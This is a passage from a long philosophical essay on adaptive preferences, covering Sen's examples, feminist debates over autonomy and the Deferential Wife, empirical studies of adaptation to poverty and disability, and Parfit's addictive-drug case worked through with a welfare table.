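This fits Vasanti well. At most, she preferred staying in a violent marriage to leaving it, when leaving meant having to support herself and giving up the hope of children. She never preferred a violent marriage to a peaceful one. A person can choose the best option available and still want something much better, as a lonely user may when she says she is satisfied with a chatbot. A theory that ranks all the lives Vasanti might have led, including ones nobody offered her, gives the right result.

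Jayamma's case is harder. She didn't complain about her pay, but she knew that complaining wouldn't change it, and it is difficult to imagine her turning down a man's wage for the same work. If she would have taken it, she ranked equal pay above unequal pay, even though she didn't actively desire it. A theory of welfare based on her preference rankings can therefore count the low wage as bad for her, while one based only on the desires she has and how far they are fulfilled may not.

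Baber's account fits her marriage less well. Suppose someone had asked Jayamma whether she would prefer a husband who shared his earnings, and she had answered that a man's money is his own. Her ranking itself would then have adapted. Baber could say that she would answer differently if she really knew what the alternative was like, and she might. But the women in Andhra Pradesh came to their new preferences through a programme designed to change their outlook. If Jayamma needed something similar, it is less clear that her later ranking would only reveal what she had preferred all along.

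Baber's reply also needs a way to judge how badly off a person is, because nearly everyone would prefer a better life to the one they have. A rich man who would like a second yacht fails to get something he ranks higher, just as Jayamma does. Baber could answer that Jayamma's unfulfilled preferences matter more to her. Since she didn't yearn for equal pay, that difference would have to show in her rankings, and it is hard to measure how much better one imagined life is than another in a way that allows comparison between two people.

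Even if Baber is right about what welfare is, Sen's criticism of how people often measure it still holds. If researchers ask Jayamma in a survey whether she is satisfied with her wages, her answer will show that she doesn't complain, but not what she would have chosen from options she never had.

### How far do poor people adapt?

Researchers have tried to measure adaptation directly, for example by asking people how much income they need and checking whether the answer rises with what they already have. Barr and Clark (2007), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Adaptation in a Developing Country Context*, noted that income aspirations rise with current income in European data, and extended the analysis to a developing country. *Inequality, social comparisons and minimum income aspirations* reports that studies in both rich and poor countries have since found the same relationship. That paper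 uses answers to a question about minimum income in a nationally representative South African survey from 2008 and 2009. Aspirations also rise with the incomes of other people in the community, so a poor person with richer neighbours may want more than her own history would suggest.

One would expect this if people adapt, but it doesn't show that they adapt completely. Suppose a woman who earns 1,000 rand a month says she needs 1,800, while a woman who earns 5,000 says she needs 5,500. Their stated needs have adapted a great deal, since the second woman earns 4,000 rand more and says she needs 3,700 more. But the poorer woman has only 56 percent of what she says she needs, and the richer one has 91 percent. Asking them would still identify the right person to help, though it would understate the difference between them. Adaptation would have to go much further to produce a reversal like the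 one in the 1944 survey.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. People who aim higher may earn more as a result, and people with higher incomes may live in places where rent and food cost more.

Another way to study adaptation is to ask people where they would draw the line between being poor and not being poor. Clark and Qizilbash took a similar approach in *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, using a survey in three locations to identify the "core poor", people who count as poor on any reasonable way of drawing the line. Some respondents set standards by which only extremely deprived people would count as poor, which could be a sign of adaptation. But Clark and Qizilbash found considerable core poverty even by these standards.

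The LibreTexts chapter also describes research by Tania Burchardt, who used the 1970 British Cohort Study to study teenagers' goals and choices. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they stayed. Burchardt's comparison comes closer to Sen's worry because it covers people who had the same opportunity, at least on paper. The opportunity may have differed in practice if some families badly needed another wage. Robeyns warns that a researcher can mistakenly blame a person's psychology for what her circumstances prevent her from doing.

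Not everyone who is poor has low aspirations. Ina Conradie worked with a group of women in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town, who discussed and examined their aspirations and then acted on them. She found no evidence that the women had adapted their aspirations to their circumstances. The programme itself might explain this, so the finding is weak evidence about women elsewhere who have nobody to discuss their plans with.

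In 2009, Clark judged that the available evidence gave only limited support to the adaptation argument and was often hard to interpret. That seems fair. Sen needs only a few clear cases to show that satisfaction and welfare can differ. But ignoring what poor people say about their own lives would be justified only if adaptation were common and large, and the studies don't show that.

### Discounting an answer and widening the options

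An official who decides that Jayamma's acceptance of her wage shouldn't count has to claim to understand her interests better than she does, and can be accused of paternalism. Requiring the kiln to pay women as much as men doesn't depend on that claim. If Jayamma really is content with the lower wage, she loses nothing by getting the higher one, unless the owner responds by hiring fewer women.

Giving people more options also makes their choices better evidence of what they want. While Vasanti had no income of her own and nowhere else to live, her staying with her husband was very weak evidence of what she wanted. If she had stayed after someone offered her a job and a safe place to live, that would have been stronger evidence, though fear or habit might still have kept her there.

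But new options don't help much if people don't know about them or think they are meant for somebody else. The sixteen-year-olds who left school, for example, had a place available. In Andhra Pradesh, officials had to decide that dirty water was a problem before the women complained about it, which meant discounting the women's silence to some extent. They could still let the women judge the results.

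Robeyns describes a procedure from the philosopher Serene Khader for development workers who suspect that people have adapted to deprivation. The worker first talks with them to find out how their preferences affect their lives. If the suspicion still seems justified, they look together for a way to change things. This is slower than a survey, but it lets people explain that they wanted something better all along and couldn't get it.

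## Women who endorse norms that subordinate them

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented a character known as the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. When he finds a better job in another city, she moves willingly and thinks little of leaving her friends. He doesn't defer to her about anything in return. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) explains that such people puzzle him because a submissive housewife seems to have something morally wrong with her, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

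Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, quotes the part of Hill's description that makes the wife hard to dismiss. The wife agrees that women are equal to men, if not superior to them, but thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Much of her happiness comes from believing that she does this very well. She says nobody is trampling on her rights, because she is glad and proud to serve her husband.

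Vasanti would have taken a peaceful marriage if anyone had offered her one, and Jayamma would probably have taken a man's wage. The wife in Hill's example would turn down a more equal marriage. She gets nearly everything she wants, so on a simple desire-satisfaction theory she is doing very well. On Hausman and McPherson's view, her choices are poor evidence of what is good for her, because she mostly looks after her husband's interests. But this doesn't show her life is going badly, and she plainly enjoys it.

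### Deformed desires

Feminist philosophers such as Ann Cudd and Anita Superson write about "deformed desires", which are shaped by oppression and help keep the person oppressed. In Cudd's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, oppressed people come to desire what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would want under other conditions. One example is a successful, popular eighteen-year-old student who regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, skin and figure. She has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. Superson thinks such desires arise only where a person's autonomy is already damaged.

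The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* lists three features of a deformed desire: it forms in response to unjust conditions, satisfying it benefits a system of domination rather than the person who has it, and it typically involves deception about what she wants or what is good for her.

The wife may well have the first mark. When a society keeps women out of good jobs, women depend on men for money and are more likely to want to please them. The second mark is harder to establish. Her husband benefits, but so does she, at least while the marriage lasts. If he leaves her at fifty, she will have no career and few friends of her own. Some feminists add that women who conform to such roles reinforce stereotypes that harm all women. That may be true, but harm to other women doesn't make her preference bad for her.

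As for deception, the wife does not falsely believe that women are inferior. If she is mistaken, it is about a woman's proper role, and learning more facts about the world would not obviously correct that mistake.

Christina Hoff Sommers rejects the claim that women have deformed desires. She argues that women's preferences are authentic now that women can vote and nobody indoctrinates them undemocratically, and that criticising those preferences is patronising. Most feminists disagree, but many think that deformed desires compete with other desires. A woman who wants to please a man who harasses her may also want to be left alone, and a critic of the first desire can appeal to the second. The wife in Hill's example has hardly any competing desires of this kind.

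### Reflecting on a preference

Most of these writers call people autonomous when they act on motives and values that are their own. On procedural accounts, a preference is a person's own if it survives the right kind of reflection, whatever the preference is for. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reflection is right, and whether the wife's preferences count as her own depends on the answer.

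Harry Frankfurt requires only that a person wholeheartedly identify with the preference. The wife meets this requirement because she has no mixed feelings about deferring. But someone would also meet it if a hypnotist had given them both a desire and wholehearted approval of it.

John Christman therefore requires that the person would not reject the preference or feel bad about it if she thought about how she came to have it. This rules out the hypnotist's victim, provided she is appalled when she finds out, but probably not the wife. If someone points out that her mother and her church taught her to serve, she may approve of what they taught her. Paul Benson objects that oppressive norms can be so deeply ingrained that a person wouldn't have resisted them even if she had noticed herself acquiring them.

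Marilyn Friedman accepts that a woman can autonomously choose subservience, or even stay with a violent husband, if she really cares about the religious or moral norms of marriage. Friedman adds that choices under such pressure are less reliable signs of what a woman cares about, and that women who reject these norms are more autonomous than women who accept them. Diana Meyers instead judges autonomy by skills such as discovering what one wants and deciding what sort of person to be. The deferential wife in Thomas Hill's example tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, so she may have had little practice at these skills.

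Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person must be ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, but only one will listen and respond to criticism. Westlund counts that woman as autonomous, even if the critics never persuade her. The wife in Hill's example supposedly fails this test because any answer she gave would rest on her husband's reasons. That isn't clear, because she does have a reply to the women's movement, and nothing in Hill's description suggests that she got it from her husband.

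Procedural accounts are attractive because they leave room for people to run their own lives in ways that others think mistaken. A nun or a traditional housewife doesn't have to adopt feminist values for her values to count as her own.

### Preferences that no reflection can rescue

Substantive accounts hold that some preferences can't be autonomous because of their content, or that a person must have certain values to be autonomous at all. In *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Lee quotes Natalie Stoljar's "feminist intuition", the idea that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous. On Stoljar's theory, the wife isn't autonomous insofar as she acts on a false norm that ties a woman's worth to pleasing men. Hill thinks she fails to respect herself because she doesn't treat herself as her husband's moral equal. Benson's milder requirement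 is that a person have a sense of her own worth, which the wife might lack even if she reasons perfectly well.

Susan Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference even if she had complete information, reasoned well and could vividly imagine how each choice would turn out, because being inferior to men is part of her sense of who she is. Babbitt thinks only something like a conversion would change the wife's mind. If she is right, the wife's deference is an informed preference, and a theory of welfare that counts informed preferences has to count satisfying it as good for her.

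The fault in these preferences doesn't seem to lie in their content, though Stoljar's intuition is easy to share. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, discusses the Angel in the House, a figure from Virginia Woolf who always takes the leg of the chicken and sits in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society came to live like this after a balanced upbringing and some reflection, people might find him strange, but Pettigrew suspects that they wouldn't question his autonomy. Conversely, if somebody used unjust means to turn the Angel into a feminist, her new preferences would have good content, but it would be odd to say that they were now her own.

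### Bargaining with patriarchy

Outsiders also have trouble telling which norms a woman accepts. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) argues that people tend to imagine women in other cultures as either prisoners of patriarchy, who comply only because someone forces them, or dupes of patriarchy, who believe in all of it.

Narayan's main example is the Pirzada women, a community of Sufi Muslims in India who live in relative seclusion and wear a burqa in public. They complain that it makes them faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. Some joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education. But they also value their reputation and their standing among other Muslim women, and the burqa lets them slip off to the cinema without their husbands recognising them. Some also rely on income from a shrine,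 which depends partly on the women's visible purity.

Narayan thinks these women are choosing a bundle. They want some parts of it and not others, but they lack the power to separate them. She calls this bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase Kandiyoti (1988) had made famous in *Bargaining with Patriarchy*.

The deferential wife in Hill's example isn't bargaining, since she asks for nothing in return. But a neighbour might not be able to tell her from a woman who defers just as much because her husband controls the money and she wants him to keep paying the school fees. Readers who know the first woman only from a philosophy essay should hesitate to assume that a real woman who defers is like her.

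Narayan proposes a thin standard of autonomy for decisions about state coercion. She counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion by others. She compares forced unveiling to a policy that lets the police chase women who wear make-up and manhandle them while they scrub their faces. The comparison is a good argument against sending in the police. It helps much less in judging whether a preference benefits the person who holds it, because the wife in Hill's example also meets Narayan's standard.

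### The charge of paternalism

Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not forcing adults to do what is good for them. If a theory implies that oppressed people lack autonomy, that reason no longer protects them from coercion. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, raises this objection to theories that treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy. These theories make oppressed people by definition less autonomous in this respect than the people who dominate them, even if both think equally clearly. Governments could also claim that coercing women increases their autonomy.

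Khader's worry is mainly practical. She describes Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and tries to seem agreeable. Her colleagues see her as more competent because of this, and she may get better cases. Her compliance probably helps sustain the expectations, but if she stopped, she would be the one to suffer for it. Someone who treats her habits as a failure of autonomy can easily miss this. Lydia is in a much better position than reformers to know what she would lose by changing, and they miss that information when they discount what she says.

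In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, Stoljar argued that women need the freedom to go against oppressive norms without losing out, which calls for better opportunities rather than coercion. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to provide an opportunity. Compulsory vaccination gives people the opportunity not to catch rubella, and the philosopher Clare Chambers has defended banning breast implants because a ban may be the best way to free women from the expectation to have large breasts. A theorist who wants to rule out such measures needs a reason, and can't easily appeal to respect for autonomy after claiming that the women have too little of it.

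A related complaint is that it is disrespectful to say that someone like the wife isn't autonomous. Friedman thinks a demanding theory of autonomy will lead people to respect fewer others. Daventry doubts this counts against such a theory, since nobody rejects a strict moral theory for being rude to the people whose actions it condemns. Daventry seems right if the question is whether a theory is true, but Khader thinks philosophers have some choice between reasonable definitions of autonomy and, when choosing one, should consider what will happen if people act on it.

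In Khader's procedure, development workers discuss a suspect preference with the person who holds it. They ask whether the preference is consistent with her basic flourishing, rather than whether it is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view "weak perfectionist", meaning that it relies on a modest account of what is good for people, much as Nussbaum's list does. A person can have a suspect preference in this sense and still be autonomous, so she keeps her say in what happens next.

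The proposal works well for a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Hill gives no sign that the wife in his example is ill, hungry or afraid, so she is a harder case. If basic flourishing means only things like health and safety, she may have it, in which case there is no reason to question her preference. If it also includes having projects of one's own, she may lack it, but so would many contented people.

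### Injustice in a preference's history

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, looks for the fault in what caused the preference. John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed forcible state intervention because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should also have asked how the women came to consent. Enoch proposes that a person's preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against that person shaped it in the right way.

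The fox in the fable passes this test because nobody wronged him. His new indifference to the grapes would fail if they had been his and someone had taken them away. The preference of the woman who starves herself also fails, even if she endorses it completely, because she formed it in a society that routinely violates her rights.

The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like this one. A kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little but a piano, and she comes to love playing. The kidnapping was unjust and caused her preference, but its injustice had nothing to do with the music. Enoch admits that he can't say exactly what separates such cases from the others.

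The test also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference. A person can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with its history and still endorsing the preference.

According to Enoch, if preferences are like itches, their history makes no difference to welfare, because an itch gives a person a reason to scratch wherever it came from. But he thinks being the author of one's own life is a separate good, which a woman doesn't gain by acting on a preference that injustice gave her. On this view, satisfying the wife's preferences may still bring her pleasure and company.

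The test removes one reason against interfering but gives no reason to interfere. Other reasons against it remain, such as the clumsiness of states and the difficulty of finding out what caused a preference. Enoch also exempts anyone choosing the best of a bad set of options. If a woman becomes a man's third wife because her community treats unmarried women even worse, she may be judging her situation correctly. Taking that option away without improving the others would wrong her further. But her consent to the marriage isn't consent to having had such poor options.

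Hill doesn't say how the deferential wife in his example grew up, so we can't yet tell whether her deference passes Enoch's test. It probably fails if teachers and employers shut her out and her family taught her that her plans mattered less than her brothers'. It may pass if she had a fair upbringing and real alternatives.

Pettigrew describes a gay man who has always prized self-reliance. He can't fight his society's homophobia alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years collective work becomes one of the things he values most. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that it isn't autonomous. Enoch could answer that the man has made the preference his own. He knows which injustice led him to it, while the wife may not recognise any injustice in her past.

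Pettigrew's other, more fundamental objection is that Enoch's test can be circular. A society might offer women roles caring for others and men roles that reward self-interest. Women would grow up somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more selfish, neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone would get the life they had learned to want. Whether this society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's test, that depends on whether the society is unjust. Pettigrew argues that these questions may have no answer, rather than one that is hard to discover.

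Enoch partly anticipates this by requiring that the injustice be separate from the damage to the preference itself. The test therefore works when a critic can point to a separate wrong, such as violence, unequal pay or a school that refuses girls. In Pettigrew's society, the critic could ask what happens to a woman who wants one of the men's roles. If people punish her, the punishment is a separate wrong, but if no woman ever wants such a role, the critic may have nothing to point to. The same difficulty would arise with anyone who gently shaped people's wants and then satisfied all of them.

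### Ignoring, questioning and changing the conditions

Deciding that a preference is suspect doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose the husband has just been offered the job in another city, and his wife says she is happy to go.

He could ignore what she says and turn the job down, on the grounds that she doesn't really want to move. But he would again be deciding for her, and she would lose a chance to do something she takes pride in. Companies face a similar complaint when they override what users say they want. Ignoring a preference is easier to defend when acting on it would do serious and lasting harm, as with the woman who starves herself, but even then it means acting on someone else's view of what is good for her.

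He could instead question the preference with her by asking which city she would choose if his career weren't at stake. She might find this very hard to answer and try to work out what he would like to hear. A friend could probably do it better. Meyers describes education programmes about female genital cutting that encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. This kind of questioning gives a person new things to consider and leaves the decision to her. It can turn into pressure, though, if the questioner won't accept that she has thought about it and still wants to go.

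Other people could change the conditions that produced the preference, for example by opening good jobs to women and making sure that divorce doesn't leave them poor. Enoch thinks a state may have reason to do this even where it has no good reason to interfere with anyone's choices. These changes might not help the wife in Hill's example, who would turn down the new options, but her daughters would grow up wanting different things. Khader warns that such changes also do harm, because people build their sense of who they are around the old norms. If the wife's friends stop admiring her devotion and start to pity her, she will lose some of the pride that made her happy because of changes she didn't choose.

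## People who adapt to a disability

Many people who have never been disabled think becoming disabled would be one of the worst things that could happen to them. Disabled people often disagree. According to Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, growing evidence suggests that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Some refuse cures. The gap between what outsiders expect and what disabled people report is known as the disability paradox.

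Sen's explanation of the widows near Calcutta, that they had got used to a bad situation, is harder to apply to disabled people. Sen could point to poor diets, which nearly everyone agrees are bad for people, but people disagree about whether a disability is bad for the person who has it.

### Mood on dialysis

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, checked whether patients with kidney failure feel as well as they say they do. Most of these patients spend about three hours attached to a blood-filtering machine three times a week. The researchers gave 49 patients a handheld computer that beeped at random times for a week and asked how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They did the same with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. Asking about the present moment makes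 it harder for people to pretend they feel better than they do or to forget the bad hours.

The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23, so it could have missed a small gap but probably not a large one. But when the healthy people imagined being on dialysis themselves, they predicted an average mood of −0.38.

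Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and cheerful people may have been more willing. But about a hundred of those who refused rated their typical mood on the same scale, and they averaged 0.74. Patients may also have lowered their standards, so that they now called a feeling "very pleasant" that they would once have called "slightly pleasant". This is harder to rule out, but Riis and colleagues doubt it, because in their other research the gap between sick and healthy people's ratings grew when the points on the scale had clear definitions.

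The patients also thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had kidney trouble, well above what the healthy people actually reported. Unlike the fox, who belittled the grapes he couldn't reach, these patients seem to have overrated the health they had lost. Their moods had adapted without lowering their opinion of being healthy. A good mood also doesn't show that someone's preferences have changed. People who turn down cures are better examples of changed preferences, but we can't infer much about them from the moods of dialysis patients.

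### Before and after

A comparison between sick and healthy people can't show how the sick ones felt before they fell ill. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British survey that questioned the same people every year, and looked at those who became too sick or disabled to work. In a group of 61 people they followed for at least five years, average life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 was about 4.8 before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, a recovery of roughly a third of the loss.

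In a larger sample, Oswald and Powdthavee compared each person's reported life satisfaction across years. They estimated that people with a moderate disability recovered about half of the initial drop in satisfaction, and people with a severe one about 30 percent. "Severe" meant being unable to do at least one everyday thing, such as dressing or climbing stairs. But when they used a method that also relies on differences between people, they no longer found any adaptation.

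The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same British and German surveys, with a method closer to this second one, and found hardly any adaptation. He followed 679 people in one survey for about seven years after they became disabled, and 272 in the other for about five. Oswald and Powdthavee admit they can't fully explain why their results differ from his. They also point out that the paralysed people in a 1978 study of accident victims were significantly less satisfied, although writers often cite the study as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as anyone else.

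*Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) is a study of more than 9,000 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered, while their ratings of their own health recovered less. This difference makes it less likely that they had simply begun to rate everything more generously. Unlike the widows, they could say that their health was poor and still be fairly satisfied with their lives.

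Some apparent adaptation to disability may just be recovery from it. *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?* (Kohler and Vanhoutte, 2025) followed over 3,500 older Europeans who began to have trouble with basic daily activities. Those whose trouble was temporary returned on average to their earlier wellbeing, but those whose trouble lasted adapted much less.

The dialysis patients did unusually well. One possible reason is that many people on dialysis can still work, whereas Oswald and Powdthavee counted people as disabled only if they couldn't. Some of the unhappiness they measured may come from losing a job and the company of colleagues. For severe and lasting disabilities, the surveys suggest that adaptation is partial at best, though probably greater than most healthy people expect.

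### Barnes's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability is a mere difference. As Lim explains in *Review of Elizabeth Barnes’ The Minority Body*, this means that being disabled doesn't in itself make a person worse off overall. It can still bring particular harms, such as pain, and Barnes accepts that some would remain even in a much more inclusive society.

The survey results don't refute this view, because becoming disabled can be very hard even if being disabled isn't. Someone who loses her sight at forty has to relearn how to cook and cross a road, while someone born blind never relied on sight to do either. But if the change were the only difficulty, people's satisfaction should return once they had learned to live differently. Lucas found that it hardly does, which is a problem for Barnes's view unless prejudice and inaccessible workplaces explain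 why people stay dissatisfied.

Many disabled people say that they value being disabled. A critic may answer that this is an adaptive preference, so it is no evidence that disability is harmless. Barnes objects that this argument is circular. Most people are content with bodily limits they have never been able to escape, and few would discount a man's contentment with being unable to get pregnant. On accounts like Nussbaum's, a preference is suspect only if a person has settled for something worse because her options were limited. The critic must therefore already believe that blindness is worse before he can apply the label to a blind woman who is happy to stay blind.

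A critic could argue that a disabled person's preference is flawed because of how it formed. Barnes replies that Elster's standard for how preferences should form is so demanding that few of anyone's preferences meet it, and that many disabled people's preferences meet less demanding standards.

He could also say that blindness is obviously worse, but Barnes points out in her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that this isn't obvious to many disabled people, and that the majority's intuitions may be a poor guide to how well a minority is doing. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, quotes her comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. The dialysis study gives her some support, since the healthy people's prediction was more than a point too low on a five-point scale.

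None of this proves that disability is neutral. A critic with separate evidence that a condition is bad for people, such as constant pain or an early death, can use it without assuming anything about their preferences. Barnes's replies also give us more reason to trust people who value being disabled than to conclude that disability makes nobody worse off. One person's testimony about her own life may be reliable without establishing how the same condition affects others.

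### When the label is warranted

Begon agrees that people misuse the idea of adaptive preferences against disabled people, but wants to keep the idea. If officials took every contented person at her word, they would miss mistreatment that nobody complains about. She proposes asking what someone is using the preference as evidence for.

A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to a person's own good because she formed it irrationally and for reasons she can't see, as the fox did. A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what society owes her, and a preference can be one kind without being the other. Suppose a wheelchair user lives in a town where none of the buses have ramps. She has taken up painting and says she doesn't miss going out. She may have adjusted sensibly and be right that her life is going well, but the council still can't cite her contentment as a reason not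 to buy accessible buses.

Begon adds that it matters how people are asked about their preferences. The painter's choices and satisfaction may both be misleading about what she is owed, but her answer may be reliable if she is asked what she would do if the buses had ramps. Calling a preference adaptive also doesn't have to be an insult. Begon counts all adaptive preferences as nonautonomous but only the well-being kind as irrational, and she thinks nearly everyone has some of that kind. The painter reasons well, but the bus service limits her autonomy.

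This partly avoids Barnes's objection. Somebody who discounts the painter's contentment must already have a view about what citizens are owed, but they don't need to believe that her body is worse than other people's. The approach is less helpful in deciding whether a deaf person is owed a cure. One could follow Nussbaum and offer the cure while letting each person refuse it, but even the decision to spend money on cures rather than interpreters may depend on how bad deafness is.

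### Bad to form and good to satisfy

The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo argues that forming an adaptive preference can be bad for a person even if satisfying it later is good for her. Some experiences change what a person cares about so thoroughly that different things become good for her. What she now wants may then be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted.

Suppose a woman loses her hearing at twenty-five because her doctor fails to treat an infection, and assume for the sake of argument that she would have been better off keeping it. By forty, she teaches in sign language, most of her friends are deaf, and she would refuse an operation to restore her hearing. Whether the loss harmed her depends on the life she would have had if the doctor had treated her, but whether the operation would benefit her depends on how it compares with carrying on as she is. It might mean years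 of learning to make sense of noise while she drifts away from her friends. Prompt treatment could therefore have been best for her at twenty-five even if refusing the operation is best for her at forty, so she could sue the doctor and still refuse the operation without contradicting herself.

Terlazzo thinks this can happen on all the main theories of welfare. A hedonist can say that the woman now enjoys her life more than she would enjoy starting again, and an objective-list theorist can point to her friendships and her skill as a teacher. The same reasoning might apply to the deferential wife in Hill's example, who could do best at fifty by keeping her marriage, even if a different upbringing would have been better for her.

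An entrenched preference isn't always good to satisfy. A woman who has always given her food to her husband and sons still suffers from hunger, even if she firmly wants to keep doing it. Barnes would question the assumption that the deaf teacher became worse off overall when she lost her hearing. Terlazzo's argument shows how the judgements about the two times can both be true, but not whether the judgement about the earlier time is true.

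Uncomfortably, this view also implies that once someone has entrenched a preference in another person, satisfying it may be the best thing left to do for her. Her present good then gives no reason to undo the change, so any complaint has to be about what was done to her at the time. People who build formal models of changing preferences face the same choice between a person's earlier and later selves.

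### Dorsey's argument

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, "it cannot be because they are adaptive", so some other fault must explain it, such as ignorance or a lack of endorsement. He takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

One way to test this is to remove the adaptation but keep the other fault, and then do the reverse. Suppose a man loses the use of his legs and comes to prefer staying at home because he wrongly believes that no nearby employer has a lift. His brother can walk but prefers staying at home because he has misread the bus timetable. Both preferences are suspect because both men are misinformed, though only one has adapted to a loss. Now suppose the disabled man knows all about the local employers and, after thinking it over, still wants to spend his days with his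 children. He might never have considered this without the accident, but it is hard to say what is wrong with his preference.

The same test works for endorsement. If he stays at home but wishes he wanted to go out, he has a reason to distrust his preference, whether it came from an injury or from shyness. Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse a preference on reflection, and it also works without a special rule about adaptation.

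A defender can answer that adaptation is still a useful warning sign. People with few options often know little about the alternatives and may have nobody to tell them more. Adaptation also tends to push people's wants towards what they already have, while ignorance in general can make them want too much or too little. A researcher who suspects adaptation therefore has some idea how to correct her results. Dorsey can accept all this, because adaptation can be evidence that something is wrong with a preference without being what makes it wrong.

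The defender might also argue that adaptation is sometimes part of the fault, as when the fox doesn't realise why he thinks the grapes are sour. But the cinema advertisement also counts as covert influence under Colburn's test, even though it takes no option away, so Dorsey could say that the fault is the covert influence rather than the adaptation.

Begon's idea of justice gives the defender a better answer. The painter might have a neighbour who also uses a wheelchair but has never liked going out. Both women are well informed, endorse their preferences and enjoy their lives, so ignorance or a lack of endorsement can't explain any difference between them. But if the council says that ramps would be wasted because neither woman wants to go anywhere, the painter, unlike her neighbour, can reply that she stopped wanting to go out because the council ran buses she couldn't board. Her adaptation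 therefore matters to what the council can say in its own defence, though not to how well her life is going.

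## A drug that creates a desire and then satisfies it

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a person who gains a desire without losing any options, unlike the fox who couldn't reach the grapes or the painter who couldn't board the bus. A man offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful in themselves. The desire becomes very painful if you go without for an hour, but the man will give you ample supplies, so you can always inject yourself at once. Otherwise, you will spend your days as you do now.

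Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described this case in an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. He expects you to turn the offer down, and to regret being an addict if the man goes ahead anyway. Your regret might be fairly mild, since the only drawbacks are the thought of being addicted and the bother of carrying supplies. But the man knows that you hold a summative theory of welfare, which adds up all of a person's satisfied desires, and he tells you, correctly on that theory, that he is about to make your life go better.

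### Adding up the mornings

A summative theory gives every satisfied desire a positive number and every frustrated desire a negative one, with larger numbers for stronger desires, and adds them up. Suppose your desire for the drug has a strength of 10 each morning and you live for another forty years, or 14,600 mornings. If you get the drug every morning, the injections add 146,000 to your welfare. The drug also frustrates your wish not to be an addict. If that wish has a strength of 2 and counts once, the total drops to 145,998.

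Two other rules give very different results. Under one, frustrated desires make a life worse, but satisfied desires add nothing. Under the other, only global desires count, meaning desires about a part of one's life as a whole, such as the wish not to be an addict. The last column below assumes that the supply fails on 146 mornings, or 1 percent of the total.

| What counts | No drug | Drug, supply never fails | Drug, supply fails on 146 mornings |
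|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires add, frustrated desires subtract | +2 | +145,998 | +143,078 |
| Only frustrated desires | 0 | −2 | −1,462 |
| Only global desires | +2 | −2 | −2 |

If satisfied desires add value, the drug is an enormous benefit and the failures hardly matter. You would be better off without it only if a failed morning were more than about 99 times as bad as a satisfied morning is good. A failed morning might be that bad, because the unmet desire soon becomes very painful, and this calculation leaves out your desire for the pain to stop.

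If only frustrated desires affect your welfare, the injections add nothing to it. The drug is slightly bad for you even if the supply never fails, because you didn't want to be an addict. Each missed injection makes you worse off. If you hadn't minded being an addict, a perfect supply would leave you exactly as well off as before.

If only global desires count, the missed injections have no direct effect. But someone who knew she would spend 146 mornings in pain would presumably want more strongly not to be an addict, so the −2 should become more negative. How much more depends on how she feels about the whole arrangement.

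You have the wish not to be an addict for forty years, so perhaps it should count every day, as the desire for the drug does. Each day on the drug would then frustrate a wish of strength 2 that would otherwise have been satisfied. That is a loss of 4, but the injection brings a gain of 10, so the drug still comes out ahead. It would come out behind only if the wish had a strength of more than 5. Parfit assumes that the wish might be far weaker than the morning desires, which is believable for a drug this harmless.

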